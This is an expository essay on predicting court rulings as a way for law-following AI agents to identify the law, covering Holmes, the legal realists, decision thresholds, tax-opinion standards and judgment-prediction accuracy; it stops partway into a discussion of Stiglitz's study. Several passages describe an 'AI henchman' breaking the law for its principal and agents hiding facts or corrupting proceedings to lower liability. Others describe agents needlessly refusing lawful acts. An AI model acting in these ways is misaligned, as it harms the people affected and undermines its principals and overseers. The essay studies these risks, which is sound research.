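# Forecasting court decisions as a way for AI to identify the law without moral judgment

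## What does it mean to call the law a prediction?

The prediction theory of law is the view that a statement of legal duty is a prediction of what courts will do. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, gave the theory its classic statement in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. Lawyers and philosophers have argued over it ever since, mostly as an account of what law is. It may now also be useful for building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that obey the law. Such systems need some way to find out what the law is, and one candidate is to forecast what a court would rule.

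The need is greatest for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a computer as a human employee would. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such agents should be loyal to their principals, the people or bodies they work for, but only within the law. Designers would build a law-following AI to refuse illegal actions even when its principal wants them. The proposal gives priority to constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) rather than demanding perfect obedience to every legal rule. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power. Programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, as older schemes for machine compliance assumed, because language models can already read statutes and judgments in ordinary prose. But the agent would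 have to determine, before it acts, whether the act would be illegal.

### A rule with a moral word in it

Identifying the law is sometimes as simple as looking up a speed limit, but often it is harder. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a state prisoner who needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. Suppose an AI agent controls the supply and an official orders it to withhold the doses as a punishment. To refuse because the order violates the Eighth Amendment, the agent apparently has to judge that withholding the medicine would be cruel, and "cruel" is a moral word.

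Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, held that nobody can identify the law without moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* summarises his view as holding that a society's law consists of the considerations its courts would be morally justified in applying. Statutes and past rulings count, but moral principles explain why they count and how much. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Legal Interpretivism*, the plain meaning of a statute's words matters most if fair notice is what gives the statute its force, whereas a principle of democratic authority would give more weight to what the assembly intended. Dworkin called his approach to the Eighth Amendment the moral reading. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, he took the framers to have banned punishments that are in fact cruel, and rejected a "dated" reading on which they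 banned only what people of their own time thought cruel. An AI agent following this approach would therefore need its own view of what is cruel. The New York Review of Books quotes Dworkin as assigning this task to "judges, lawyers, citizens" alike. McConnell, in *The Importance of Humility in Judicial Review*, objects that judges who read the Constitution this way decide on their "own views about political morality". That is a little too simple, since Dworkin (2015), in *The Arduous Virtue of Fidelity*, also required interpreters to respect the history of a clause's enforcement, even against the best reading of its text taken alone, though they must still decide which principles make the best sense of that history.

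Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts, such as what a legislature enacted or what judges customarily treat as binding, and not on whether the law is any good. Inclusive positivists add that these social facts can make a moral test part of the law. For example, Americans adopted a constitutional text that makes cruelty a ground for striking down a punishment, so whether a punishment is lawful in the United States depends partly on whether it is cruel. If they had adopted a different text, it might not. Inclusive positivists agree with Dworkin that moral merit can settle a legal question, but they disagree with him about why. They think a source of law is what requires the agent to ask whether withholding the medicine is cruel.

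Exclusive positivists, of whom Joseph Raz (1939–2022) was the most influential, hold that moral tests never become part of the law. Raz argued that an authority is useful when people do better by following its directives than by weighing the underlying reasons for themselves, and that it cannot help them in this way if they must weigh those reasons to learn what the directive is. The content of law must therefore be discoverable from its sources alone. On this account, a judge applying the word "cruel" has to do some moral reasoning that is not part of the law, much as an official calculating interest under a tax statute uses arithmetic that is not part of the tax code. The judge's ruling then becomes a new source. American courts have read the Eighth Amendment to forbid prison officials from being deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs, and an agent could apply that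 test to the withheld medicine with much less thought about the nature of cruelty.

The moral question is therefore less pressing where there are many precedents. Where there are few, the three positions require much the same of the agent, though they describe it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that defends positivism, grants that applying a legal ban on cruelty requires working out what is cruel, and that this is "in the first instance a moral matter". Designers have reason to be uneasy about leaving that matter to an AI, because people disagree about cruelty and one widely used model would apply the same view in every prison that installed it. The forecasting approach is meant to avoid this problem by having the agent treat its forecast of a court's ruling as its measure of what is lawful. Instead of judging whether withholding the medicine is cruel, the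 agent predicts whether a court would hold that it is. That looks like a question of fact, though it is open to dispute whether the agent can avoid moral judgment for long.

### The bad man and his lawyer

Holmes delivered the lecture on 8 January 1897 at the dedication of a new building for Boston University's law school. *Holmes's Path* (Seipp, 1997) identifies two errors he meant to attack in it, confusing law with morality and confusing it with logic. He had already expressed the predictive idea in a notice of 1872, where he wrote that the only question for the lawyer is "how will the judges act?"

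Holmes began with the reason people pay for legal advice. In a modern state, judges command the public force, and people want to know when they risk meeting something so much stronger than themselves. Lawyers predict this from six centuries of reports, treatises and statutes, which Holmes called scattered prophecies of the cases "in which the axe will fall". General rules, whether in a textbook or a statute, make those prophecies easier to remember. On this view, a fact is legally relevant if changing it would change what the court does. In Holmes's example, a lawyer stating a client's case leaves out that the client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act the same way whatever the client wore.

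To keep morality out of the forecast, Holmes asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares only about the material consequences that courts may impose on him. He is indifferent to his neighbours' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he has as much reason as a good man to learn the law's limits. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do in fact, not whether a rule follows from reason or from some admired principle. Holmes said he was "much of this mind" and defined the law as "nothing more pretentious" than the prophecies of what the courts will do.

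Holmes held that to say a man has a legal duty is to predict that if he does or omits certain things, a court will make him suffer for it in some particular way. Most people suppose that the duty exists first and that the law attaches a penalty to its breach, but Holmes thought this got the order backwards. He tested his definition on property. A company with statutory power to take land acts lawfully and pays the land's fair value, and a person who wrongfully takes goods and cannot return them also pays their fair value. One act is called "right" and the other "wrong", but the payment is the same, and apart from a couple of minor doctrines the bad man can find no difference. Similarly, Holmes held that the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you do not keep it. He knew that in some cases a court orders a person to perform and jails him if he refuses, but he put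 these aside as exceptions on which it would be unwise to build a general theory. This is a weak reply, since in those cases the court plainly insists on the act and does not let the person pay damages instead.

Holmes's other purpose was to free legal vocabulary from moral confusion. Lawyers talk of rights, duties, malice, intent and negligence, and Holmes thought that they slid from the legal sense of these words to the moral one without noticing. One of his examples is a parson who repeated in a sermon a story from a book of martyrs, about a man who had helped to torture a saint and had died in torment as a result. The man was in fact alive and in the congregation, and he sued. The chief justice told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had spoken innocently, without malice. By Holmes's day a court could hold a person liable for a damaging falsehood told without ill will,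 but the pleadings still called such conduct "malicious". The word had come to mean only that the conduct, in the circumstances known to the speaker, plainly tended to cause harm. Holmes often wondered whether lawyers would gain by banishing every word of moral significance from the law. He admitted that they would lose some history and majesty, but he thought they would think more clearly.

Holmes asked his listeners to imagine themselves indifferent to higher things for a moment, only to learn what the law is. He warned them against hearing his view as cynicism, and in the same passage called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". He did not deny that law and morality influence each other, and he thought it certain that courts had enforced many bad laws. Later in the lecture, he argued that behind the logical form of a judgment lies a view, often unconscious, about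 the worth of competing policies, and he wanted judges to weigh social advantage openly. The forecaster is therefore meant to set moral judgment aside while predicting judges whose own values affect their rulings.

Scholars disagree about how broadly Holmes meant his prediction theory. The legal scholar Thomas Grey reads it as a guideline for a limited purpose, not a general truth about law. Strasser, in *Holmes on Law and Morality* (2006), doubts that the purpose was so narrow, because Holmes endorsed the bad man's view in his own voice and then published the lecture for a professional readership. But Strasser also thinks that critics make too much of the bad man. He imagines a country, Uprightland, whose constitution requires the law to mirror morality exactly. Bad men could live there too, and would obey its moral laws out of fear of prison. The example therefore shows that people may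 obey the law for reasons unrelated to morality, but it leaves open how far the content of law and morality coincide. Alschuler, in *The Descending Trail* (1997), rejects charitable readings of Holmes. He points out that one can grant that moral sentiments shape the law and still regard those sentiments as matters of taste or as claptrap, which is roughly what he believes Holmes did. Alschuler may well be right about Holmes, but this hardly matters for the forecasting approach, because a rule of thumb for finding the law can work whatever its inventor thought of morals.

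A more important objection is that the bad man behaves better than his motives would suggest. Strasser notes that he never asks about his chances of escaping detection, or of bribing or blackmailing the judge. Alschuler adds that a man who truly cared only about consequences would have no special interest in courts over other government agencies, and that Holmes smuggled a good deal of "ought" into his definition by choosing them. Whatever this does to Holmes's theory, it separates two questions an AI agent might ask itself, namely whether a court would hold the act unlawful if the case came before it and whether anyone will impose consequences on the principal.

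O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that cares only about the principal's exposure. It breaks the law for its principal whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. They compare it to Holmes's bad man, but note that on a reading by the philosopher David Luban it resembles a *very* bad man, who would also obstruct the collection of the fine. Their law-following AI should instead behave like a person who takes what the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, accepting a rule as a standard for guiding and criticising conduct. Such an agent could still use forecasts to find out what the law is, as the bad man does, but it would not share his reason for obeying it. In the prison, it would refuse to withhold the medicine if it expected that a court would condemn the act, even when it was sure that no court would ever hear of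 it.

### What the realists added

If law is a prediction of what judges will do, one needs some account of why they do it. Holmes denied that logic alone supplies the answer, but he did not fully explain judges' decisions himself. The legal realists, whose movement was strongest in the United States in the 1920s and 1930s, took up the question. They explained rulings by what judges do and why, not by written rules alone. Seipp records that many later scholars claimed Holmes's 1897 lecture as a forerunner of their own work, and his examples include a 1930 book by the realist Jerome Frank.

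Karl Llewellyn, who taught law at Columbia, put the realist thesis most bluntly in *The Bramble Bush* (1930), a set of lectures for new students, where he said that what officials do about disputes is the law itself. He counted sheriffs, clerks and jailers as officials, so his definition was wider than Holmes's. He later conceded that the statement was at best part of the truth. He still treated rules as aids to prediction. In a 1930 article, he distinguished the "paper rules" in the books from the "real rules", the regularities in what courts actually do, and treated the fit between them as something to investigate case by case. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), he argued that the rulings of appeal courts are fairly predictable because shared training and craft steady the judges.

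Frank, a practising lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, was far more sceptical. In *Law and the Modern Mind*, he argued that for any particular person, the law on a given set of facts is a court's decision on those facts, and that until a court has decided, there is only a lawyer's guess. He thought that judges commonly reach a conclusion first and find the rule afterwards, and that the conclusion depends chiefly on the judge's personality. Even so, he doubted that one could forecast rulings by studying judges. He came to focus mainly on trial courts, where the outcome depends on which witness a judge or jury believes, and even a perfectly clear rule gives the forecaster little help.

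Felix Cohen, a philosopher and government lawyer, argued in "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935) that a legal concept has meaning only through its connection with actual decisions. To decide whether someone may sue a corporation in New York, a court asks "where" the corporation is, but a corporation has no location. Cohen thought the useful questions were what courts do in such cases and what they ought to do. But he rejected Frank's view that rulings are a product of temperament. He argued that courts behave fairly regularly, for largely social reasons: the habits of the profession, the economic pressures on a case, and the backgrounds that judges share.

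These disagreements matter to anyone who builds a forecasting model, because each view suggests using different data. If Llewellyn was right, a model should learn a great deal from statutes and earlier opinions. On Frank's view, the judge's name should be more useful than either, and we should expect poor forecasts of trial results however good the data are. Cohen would have wanted information about the parties, the industry and the times. The realists argued mostly from experience and example, and could not test their views against thousands of decisions at once.

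### Why the idea appeals to designers of AI

O'Keefe and colleagues consider how a law-following AI should decide whether an act is probably illegal. It could reason from the legal materials to its own conclusion, but they worry that it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them, which could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more intuitively appealing for the AI to predict how a court would likely decide, because this ties it to an existing human authority that most lawyers already treat as final. They do not adopt the method, and they list serious limits to it. They also distinguish it from the prediction theory of law, which Hart and others have attacked as an account of what law is. Even if those critics are right, a person or a machine may be justified in using predictions to decide how to act when the law is uncertain.

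The other attraction is that forecasts can be checked against outcomes. If a model concludes that withholding medicine is cruel, there is no agreed answer to compare it with. If it puts the chance that a given court will find a violation at 80 per cent, the court will eventually settle the question in a published, dated ruling. A developer can collect many such forecasts and measure how often they prove right. Holmes wrote that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics". He was thinking more of studying what rules achieve than of forecasting cases, but computer scientists have readily claimed him as a forerunner. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) treats his lecture as the natural starting point for any theory of judgment prediction, the research task of predicting case outcomes with statistical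 or language models. *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), a survey of language models in law, also connects his theory with this task.

According to the survey, the task turns a legal dispute into a standard machine learning problem. The model receives the facts of a case and the relevant law. In a criminal case, it may have to choose one or more charges from a fixed list or estimate the length of the sentence as a number. The court's actual decision serves as the correct answer.

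Court decisions are a useful test of a model's predictions only if the model has not already seen them, and researchers have been careless about this. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) reports that over a hundred papers in recent years have claimed to predict court outcomes from the text of proceedings, and that many of them used the text of the final judgment, including the verdict. A model given that text can find the verdict without predicting it. The lawyer Holmes described had to advise a client before the judge ruled, using the papers that existed at the time, so a fair test gives the model only those papers.

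## How would an AI act on forecasts of court rulings?

Cullen O'Keefe's blog post *Law-Following AI 1* (2022) sketches how an agent might act on legal forecasts. The agent sorts the actions it is considering into three classes. It does not take actions that are clearly illegal. A robot moving a box, for instance, steers around a vase because breaking it would plainly violate the owner's rights. The agent goes ahead with actions that raise no legal doubt. If an action might be illegal, it consults a legal expert system, which O'Keefe calls the Counselor. The agent gives the Counselor all the relevant information and receives an opinion on the expected legal consequences. It then weighs those consequences against the benefit to its principal and decides whether to act.

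The Counselor could be a human lawyer or part of the agent itself. O'Keefe expected an automated Counselor to be more robust and efficient in the long run. The Counselor estimates how an idealized legal dispute would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts and the two sides had equal "legal firepower", whereas a lawyer advising Holmes's bad man estimates what will happen to the client. O'Keefe idealized the dispute to exclude factors that affect who wins but not whether the act was lawful, such as procedural obstacles or one side's better lawyers. He also did so for safety, because a capable agent that only wanted to reduce its actual liability could hide what it had done or corrupt the proceedings.

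O'Keefe distinguished two kinds of forecast. An actual-court forecast estimates what a real court would rule, including its biases and errors. An idealized forecast estimates what a fair and fully informed tribunal would rule, and O'Keefe suggested that this tribunal might be a specially designed, simulated arbitration panel. He thought the idealized version might be more convenient to work with, partly because it avoids the oddities of a lawsuit in which an AI is a party. He did not discuss the drawback that an imaginary tribunal never issues a ruling, so nobody can score the forecast against the outcome. Developers could test the forecaster only indirectly, for example on real cases where the facts were undisputed and the parties were well matched.

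The 2025 article treats the choice of method for identifying the law as an open research question. O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow the law or just justifying what it already planned to do. Forecasts help with this, because an agent that regularly understated the risk of its own plans would build up a record of wrong predictions. They also help when the law is indeterminate, and not only when it is hard to discern, because a court must still decide the case. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which influences on a judge the forecast may count, and what to do about rules that are unlikely ever to reach a court.

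In August 2025, more than forty scholars of law, computer science and related subjects discussed these questions at a workshop in Cambridge. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call judgment prediction "one crucial task" for such systems, because designers may want an agent to judge an act's legality by predicting what "some court(s)" will do. They add that the legal system also depends on explanations. If an agent refuses an official's order and gives only an 80 per cent probability that a court would find it illegal, the official has no reasoning to dispute. One remedy they describe is the argument graph, which sets out the steps of a legal argument in symbols so that a person can inspect each one. However, the graph justifies a legal conclusion, and a judge may reach that conclusion for other reasons or not reach it at all.

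### What the forecaster has to be asked

The question "Would a court hold this unlawful?" is too vague to have a probability. The designer has to specify the act, the applicable law, the court and the date of the ruling.

The forecast depends most on how the act is described, and the agent writes the description. Suppose the agent that controls the prisoner's medicine asks whether a prison pharmacy may miss a day's dose. The forecaster might put the risk of a violation low. It should put the risk much higher if the agent adds that an official wants the doses withheld as a punishment and that the prisoner's sight is at stake. O'Keefe recognised in 2022 that an agent seeking favourable advice might hide its knowledge or intentions from the Counselor. He proposed forecasting a dispute in which all the parties know everything relevant. But the Counselor still has to get the facts from somewhere,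 and O'Keefe listed getting an AI to report its knowledge and plans honestly among the unsolved problems. The facts may also include a state of mind, since many acts are unlawful only if the person intended or foresaw the harm, and it is unclear how to apply such tests to a machine.

The forecaster must also consider every ground on which the act could be unlawful. If an act has an independent 10 per cent chance of violating each of three statutes, the chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. An agent that refuses any act with more than a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful would approve this one if it checked each statute separately, but refuse it if it considered them together.

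Working out which jurisdiction's law applies is harder for software than for most people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. Courts have principles for choosing between conflicting laws, and an agent could try to apply them using location data, information about the user and the terms of any contract. It would also need regularly updated records of each jurisdiction's law. The paper leaves open who should have the authority to choose. The user probably should not choose alone, because they would have a reason to pick the most lenient country. O'Keefe's 2022 sketch lists jurisdiction among the details that an idealized dispute can ignore. That can be right about which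 court has the power to hear a case, but not about which country's law applies, because an act may be lawful in one country and a crime in another.

Within a jurisdiction, the designer has to choose which court's rulings the AI predicts. A trial judge may condemn an act that the court of appeal would probably allow. If the point of forecasting is to defer to whoever settles the law, it makes sense to predict the final ruling, assuming the losing side appeals as far as it can. But few disputes go that far, so the forecaster would have fewer examples to learn from. Trial rulings provide more data, but predicting them gives individual judges more influence. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change the law for every law-following agent in the United States. They suggest that disputes about the law governing these agents should first go to a panel of district judges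 chosen at random from around the country.

Courts often rule years after an act, so the designer has to choose a date for the forecast. The AI could predict how a court would rule if it heard the case on the day of the act, or how it will rule when the case reaches it. An agent that used the later date could break a statute today because it predicted that the Supreme Court would strike the statute down next year. Using the day of the act seems safer, since it holds the agent to the same current law as everyone else. The forecaster would still need access to rulings issued after its training ended.

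### Turning a probability into a decision

Suppose that an act is worth $100,000 to the agent's principal. There is a 5 per cent chance that someone will sue. If they do, there is a 30 per cent chance that the court will hold the act unlawful, in which case it will award $1,000,000 in damages. The bad man multiplies these figures to find his expected cost:

0.05 × 0.30 × $1,000,000 = $15,000

This is much less than $100,000, so he acts.

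A law-following agent could instead use a threshold, the highest probability of illegality at which it will act. If the probability is 30 per cent, the agent refrains with a threshold of 20 per cent and acts with a threshold of 50 per cent. The 5 per cent chance of a suit does not affect either decision.

The agent ignores that figure because it has no bearing on whether the act is lawful. People may fail to sue because they are poor or afraid, or because they never find out what happened to them. The bad man would go ahead even if he were certain that the act was illegal, since his expected cost would still be only $50,000. He would refrain from the original act if the chance of a suit rose above one in three, although the act would be no more or less legal than before. He also has a reason to hide the evidence. Reducing the chance of a suit from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower his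 expected cost by $12,000, so he would pay up to that amount to do it. An agent with a threshold gains nothing by concealment, provided that it forecasts how a court would rule on the facts it knows rather than the facts someone could prove.

The agent with a threshold also has a practical advantage over the bad man, because it can decide without estimating the chance of getting caught. That chance is often the figure people know least about. Lawsky (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax Law*, criticises economic models of tax compliance for overlooking this, because taxpayers do not know the probability that the government will select their returns for audit.

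The rule in O'Keefe's 2022 sketch falls between the two. The Counselor assumes there is a dispute, so the 5 per cent doesn't enter the calculation, but the agent still weighs the expected consequences against the benefit. Here the expected damages are 30 per cent of $1,000,000, or $300,000, so the agent refrains. If the damages were only $200,000, the expected cost would be $60,000 and the agent would act, although the act would be just as likely to be illegal. This is close to Holmes's view that the duty to keep a contract is only a duty to pay damages for breaking it. O'Keefe proposed giving legal risks a heavy weight, but the agent would still break the law for a large enough benefit. Such an agent resembles an AI henchman, so a threshold fits the 2025 article better.

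The designer still has to choose the threshold. A threshold of zero would make the agent useless, because almost any act has some chance of turning out to be unlawful. In 2022, O'Keefe rejected the goal of minimising illegality for this reason, and the 2025 article also doubts that an agent should never take an action that it predicts may be unlawful. One way to choose is to compare the two mistakes the agent can make. Let R be the loss when it refuses an act that was lawful, and W the harm when it commits an act that was unlawful. If p is the probability that the act is unlawful, the expected loss from refusing is (1 − p)R and the expected loss from acting is pW. Acting is better when

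p < R / (R + W)

An AI that uses a threshold of 50 per cent therefore treats an unlawful act and a needless refusal as equally bad, while one that uses a threshold of 20 per cent treats the unlawful act as four times as bad.

So one threshold will not suit every law. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that it matters far more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, so the threshold for homicide should be much lower. But needless refusals can also do serious harm. In the workshop proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. A forecast of what a court would rule does not supply values for R and W, so somebody has to set them.

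The acceptable level of risk also depends on how many decisions the AI makes. A lawyer might tell a client that a 15 per cent risk of illegality is acceptable for one transaction. If a widely used agent takes 1,000 actions with a 15 per cent risk each, and its forecasts are accurate, about 150 of those actions will be unlawful. Designers who think that is too many will want a lower risk threshold than a careful human adviser would use for a single client.

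Any sharp threshold also produces arbitrary results close to the line. No forecaster can reliably distinguish a 19 per cent risk from a 21 per cent risk, yet an agent with a threshold of 20 per cent would act in one case and refuse in the other. A better design would have a band of uncertainty in which the agent consults a human lawyer, asks its principal for more facts, or looks for a safer way to do the task. For example, it might act below 10 per cent, refuse above 30 per cent, and take one of these steps in between. The band cannot be very wide, because an agent that had to consult a lawyer about every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, a problem noted in the workshop proceedings. O'Keefe argued, in reply to a reader of his 2022 post, that if nobody had yet deliberated about similar acts, the uncertainty would count against acting and might be decisive. That is reasonable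 when doing nothing is harmless. In the prison, though, doing nothing means that the prisoner misses a dose. The agent should continue the medicine while it waits for an answer, because it can stop the doses later if necessary, whereas the prisoner's sight cannot be restored.

### The example of US tax advice

American tax advisers have worked with graded probabilities of this kind for decades. A taxpayer who substantially understates their income tax can owe a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment. Whether the penalty applies depends partly on how strong the taxpayer's legal position was, so advisers write opinions at standard levels of confidence. Wood LLP's *Reasonable Basis Underdog* lists four common levels, which in ascending order are "reasonable basis", "substantial authority", "more likely than not" and "should".

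Only "more likely than not" has an exact figure in the regulations. The current rule, *Substantial understatement of income tax* in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines it as a greater than 50 per cent likelihood that the position will be upheld. An older regulation, *Substantial authority*, referred more explicitly to the likelihood of the position "being upheld in litigation". The regulations define a reasonable basis only in words. Under *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations* (2011), the standard is "significantly higher than not frivolous", and a merely arguable position does not qualify. The Federal Bar Association's *Reliance on Authorities Penalties and Penalty Defenses* (2022) puts a reasonable basis at 20 per cent or more, and a further standard, "realistic possibility of success", at about one in three. The substantial authority standard lies between a reasonable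 basis and more likely than not, but the regulations give no percentage for it.

These percentages measure the chance that the position is right, whereas the agent's threshold measures the chance that the act is unlawful. The act in the example has a 70 per cent chance of being lawful, so it easily meets the "more likely than not" standard. An agent with a 50 per cent threshold applies roughly that standard. An agent with a 20 per cent threshold applies a far stricter one, since it requires an 80 per cent chance of being right. A taxpayer with only a reasonable basis may be relying on a position that has just a 20 per cent chance of being right.

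At every level, the chance of escaping notice does not count. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the possibility that the government will not audit a return, or will not raise the item if it does, "is not relevant" to whether a position has a reasonable basis or substantial authority. For certain tax shelters, taxpayers must also disregard the possibility of a settlement. The Treasury's rules of practice, also in the Code, forbid advisers to consider the chance of avoiding an audit when they give written advice. A similar rule, reprinted in Tax Notes, applies to people who prepare returns. *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* (Tax Notes Federal, 2019) acknowledges that clients know audits are rare, but an opinion is meant to convey the likelihood of winning if the government does examine the issue. In the example, the adviser reports the 30 per cent and leaves out the 5 per cent.

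The tax rules also settle most of the other points that an agent's designer would have to specify. An adviser giving written advice must make reasonable efforts to find the relevant facts and may not rely unreasonably on a client's account. A position qualifies if it had substantial authority either when the taxpayer filed the return or on the last day of the tax year. Where the taxpayer lives usually makes no difference, but a controlling precedent from the federal appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's case is enough by itself to give a position substantial authority. A taxpayer who has a reasonable basis but lacks substantial authority can generally avoid the understatement penalty by disclosing the position on a form attached to the return, unless it concerns a tax shelter. An agent in its band of uncertainty could similarly act openly and notify someone with the power to object.

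The comparison supports using thresholds and ignoring the chance of getting caught better than it supports predicting judges. To decide whether there is substantial authority, an adviser weighs statutes, rulings and other official sources by their relevance and persuasiveness. A well-reasoned reading of the statute can be enough even if no court has considered the point, and two opposite positions can both have substantial authority. This is largely first-order legal reasoning, in which the adviser works out what the sources require without asking what a judge will say. Even under the 50 per cent test, the adviser must reach the figure through this kind of analysis. The figures are also rough, and *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* accepts that one competent adviser may say "more likely than not" where another says "should".

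Designers also should not simply copy the percentages used in tax law. A taxpayer who loses in court still has to pay the tax, so payment usually repairs the damage. Letting people act on a 20 per cent chance of being right is therefore tolerable in tax, but it would not be for an agent deciding whether to withhold medicine.

Holding an adviser to a stricter standard than the client has also proved awkward in US tax law. In 2007 Congress required tax return preparers to believe that an undisclosed position was more likely than not to succeed, while taxpayers themselves still needed only substantial authority. According to The Tax Adviser, both tax officials and practitioners criticised the change, chiefly because it could set preparers' interests against those of their clients. A preparer might need a position disclosed for their own protection when the client did not. Congress later brought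 the two standards back into line. An AI agent with a 20 per cent threshold would be in a similar position to those preparers. It would refuse to do things that its principal could do personally without penalty, which would give the principal a reason to look for a less scrupulous agent.

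## How accurately can court rulings be forecast?

An agent that refuses any act with more than a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful needs a forecaster that can tell a 10 per cent risk from a 40 per cent one. Few published results measure this ability. Most report accuracy, the share of rulings that a system predicted correctly, which means little without knowing how accurate it would be to make the same guess every time. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, puts the historical share of US Supreme Court cases won by the petitioner, the side that asked the Court to review the decision below, at 66 per cent or more. Always guessing that the petitioner will win would therefore be right about two times in three.

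### The early systems

In the best-known early test, Theodore Ruger and colleagues (2004) compared a statistical model with 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers in forecasting the Supreme Court's 2002 term, with all forecasts made before the Court heard argument. The model used six facts about each case: the appeals court it came from, the subject, the type of party on each side, whether the decision below was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner raised a constitutional claim. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz 2026) reports that the model predicted 75 per cent of the cases correctly. The experts, who forecast only cases in their own fields, predicted 59 per cent correctly, or 66 per cent when the researchers pooled their answers on each case. The model and the experts were about equally accurate on the votes of individual justices, at 67 to 68 per cent.

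Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) instead trained a model on the text of 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, half of which found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They reported 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A year later, Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a model on a much longer record of Supreme Court decisions. According to Digital Trends' *Machine learning algorithm can accurately predict Supreme Court outcomes*, it correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 decisions and 71.9 per cent of 240,000 votes between 1816 and 2015. For each period, they trained the model only on data from earlier periods.

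These three figures do not measure the same thing, even though all are between 70 and 80 percent. Ruger's model and Katz's used facts about a case that mostly existed before the ruling, while the European model used the judgment itself.

### Facts written after the decision

The European study nearly gave its model the verdict. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* that the input still contained passages of the court's argument that referred to the outcome. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) had already attacked the study's design in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*.

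Deleting those passages does not solve the problem, because the decision also shapes the judgment's account of the facts, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. Before a ruling, each side has its own version of what happened, and witnesses may change theirs at the hearing. The judge decides whom to believe, leaves out facts that are irrelevant to the legal rule that turned out to matter, and writes up the rest to fit the result. A lawyer advising a client does not have this account, and neither does an agent deciding whether to act.

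Medvedeva and colleagues trained and tested models on the same European court cases twice, once with early summaries of the applicant's story and once with the facts from the final judgments. The court publishes these summaries for some applications when it notifies the government concerned, often years before it rules. The best model scored 0.92 on the facts from the judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Even 0.64 may overstate what an agent could do, since the court's staff write the summaries and attach questions to the government that show how the court classifies the complaint in law. Medvedeva and colleagues also describe an American study on predicting whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against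 lawyers. The score was 0.52 with the text of the complaint alone, and rose to 0.70 only after the association's staff had assigned codes to the allegations, which meant a person had already done part of the legal work.

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023) separates three tasks that researchers had been calling prediction: identifying an outcome stated in the text, categorising a finished judgment by outcome from the rest of its text, and forecasting the outcome from documents that existed before the judgment. Only forecasting is useful to a law-following agent. Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 and found 12 that used data suitable for forecasting. Papers outside those 12 reported accuracies as high as 99 per cent for French courts and 98 per cent for the European court. Among the few that forecast from text,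 only one exceeded 70 per cent, reaching 75 per cent on the European court's early summaries. A later study with similar data achieved between 65 and 68 per cent.

A single score can also hide a model's weakness on one type of ruling. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) distinguishes rulings that extend the law's reach from rulings that narrow it. A leading model had an F1 score of 75 out of 100 on the first type and 10 on the second, which is worse than random guessing. An agent built on such a model might recognise much of what courts condemn but almost none of what they have considered and allowed.

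### Stiglitz's test on the 2024 term

Stiglitz's study, published in April 2026, avoids most of these faults. His data cover the Supreme Court's argued cases since the 2010 term, about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. For each case he collected the decision below, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument, and used language models to extract the legal stakes and how often each justice questioned each side. Using the terms up to 2023, he trained an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, to predict whether each justice would vote to reverse or affirm. He tested it on the 2024 term, which ran from October 2024 to the summer of 2025. He gave it no press commentary and no information about when the Court ruled, since a long delay can suggest a divided bench.

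Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model's training data cannot include the rulings it had to predict. But the language models that extracted the features may have been trained on data from after the rulings, in which case their summaries could reflect the outcomes.

Stiglitz turned vote predictions into case forecasts by simulating the vote in each case 10,000 times. In each simulation, every justice votes at random according to the predicted probability, with an adjustment because justices' votes tend to be correlated. The forecast for the case is the share of simulations that end in reversal. A model can predict the winner despite getting several votes wrong, if the errors don't change the majority, and it can also miss the winner when it gets most votes right.

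Stiglitz compared his results with those of FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which people predict the justices' votes, and reran the older statistical methods on the same term.

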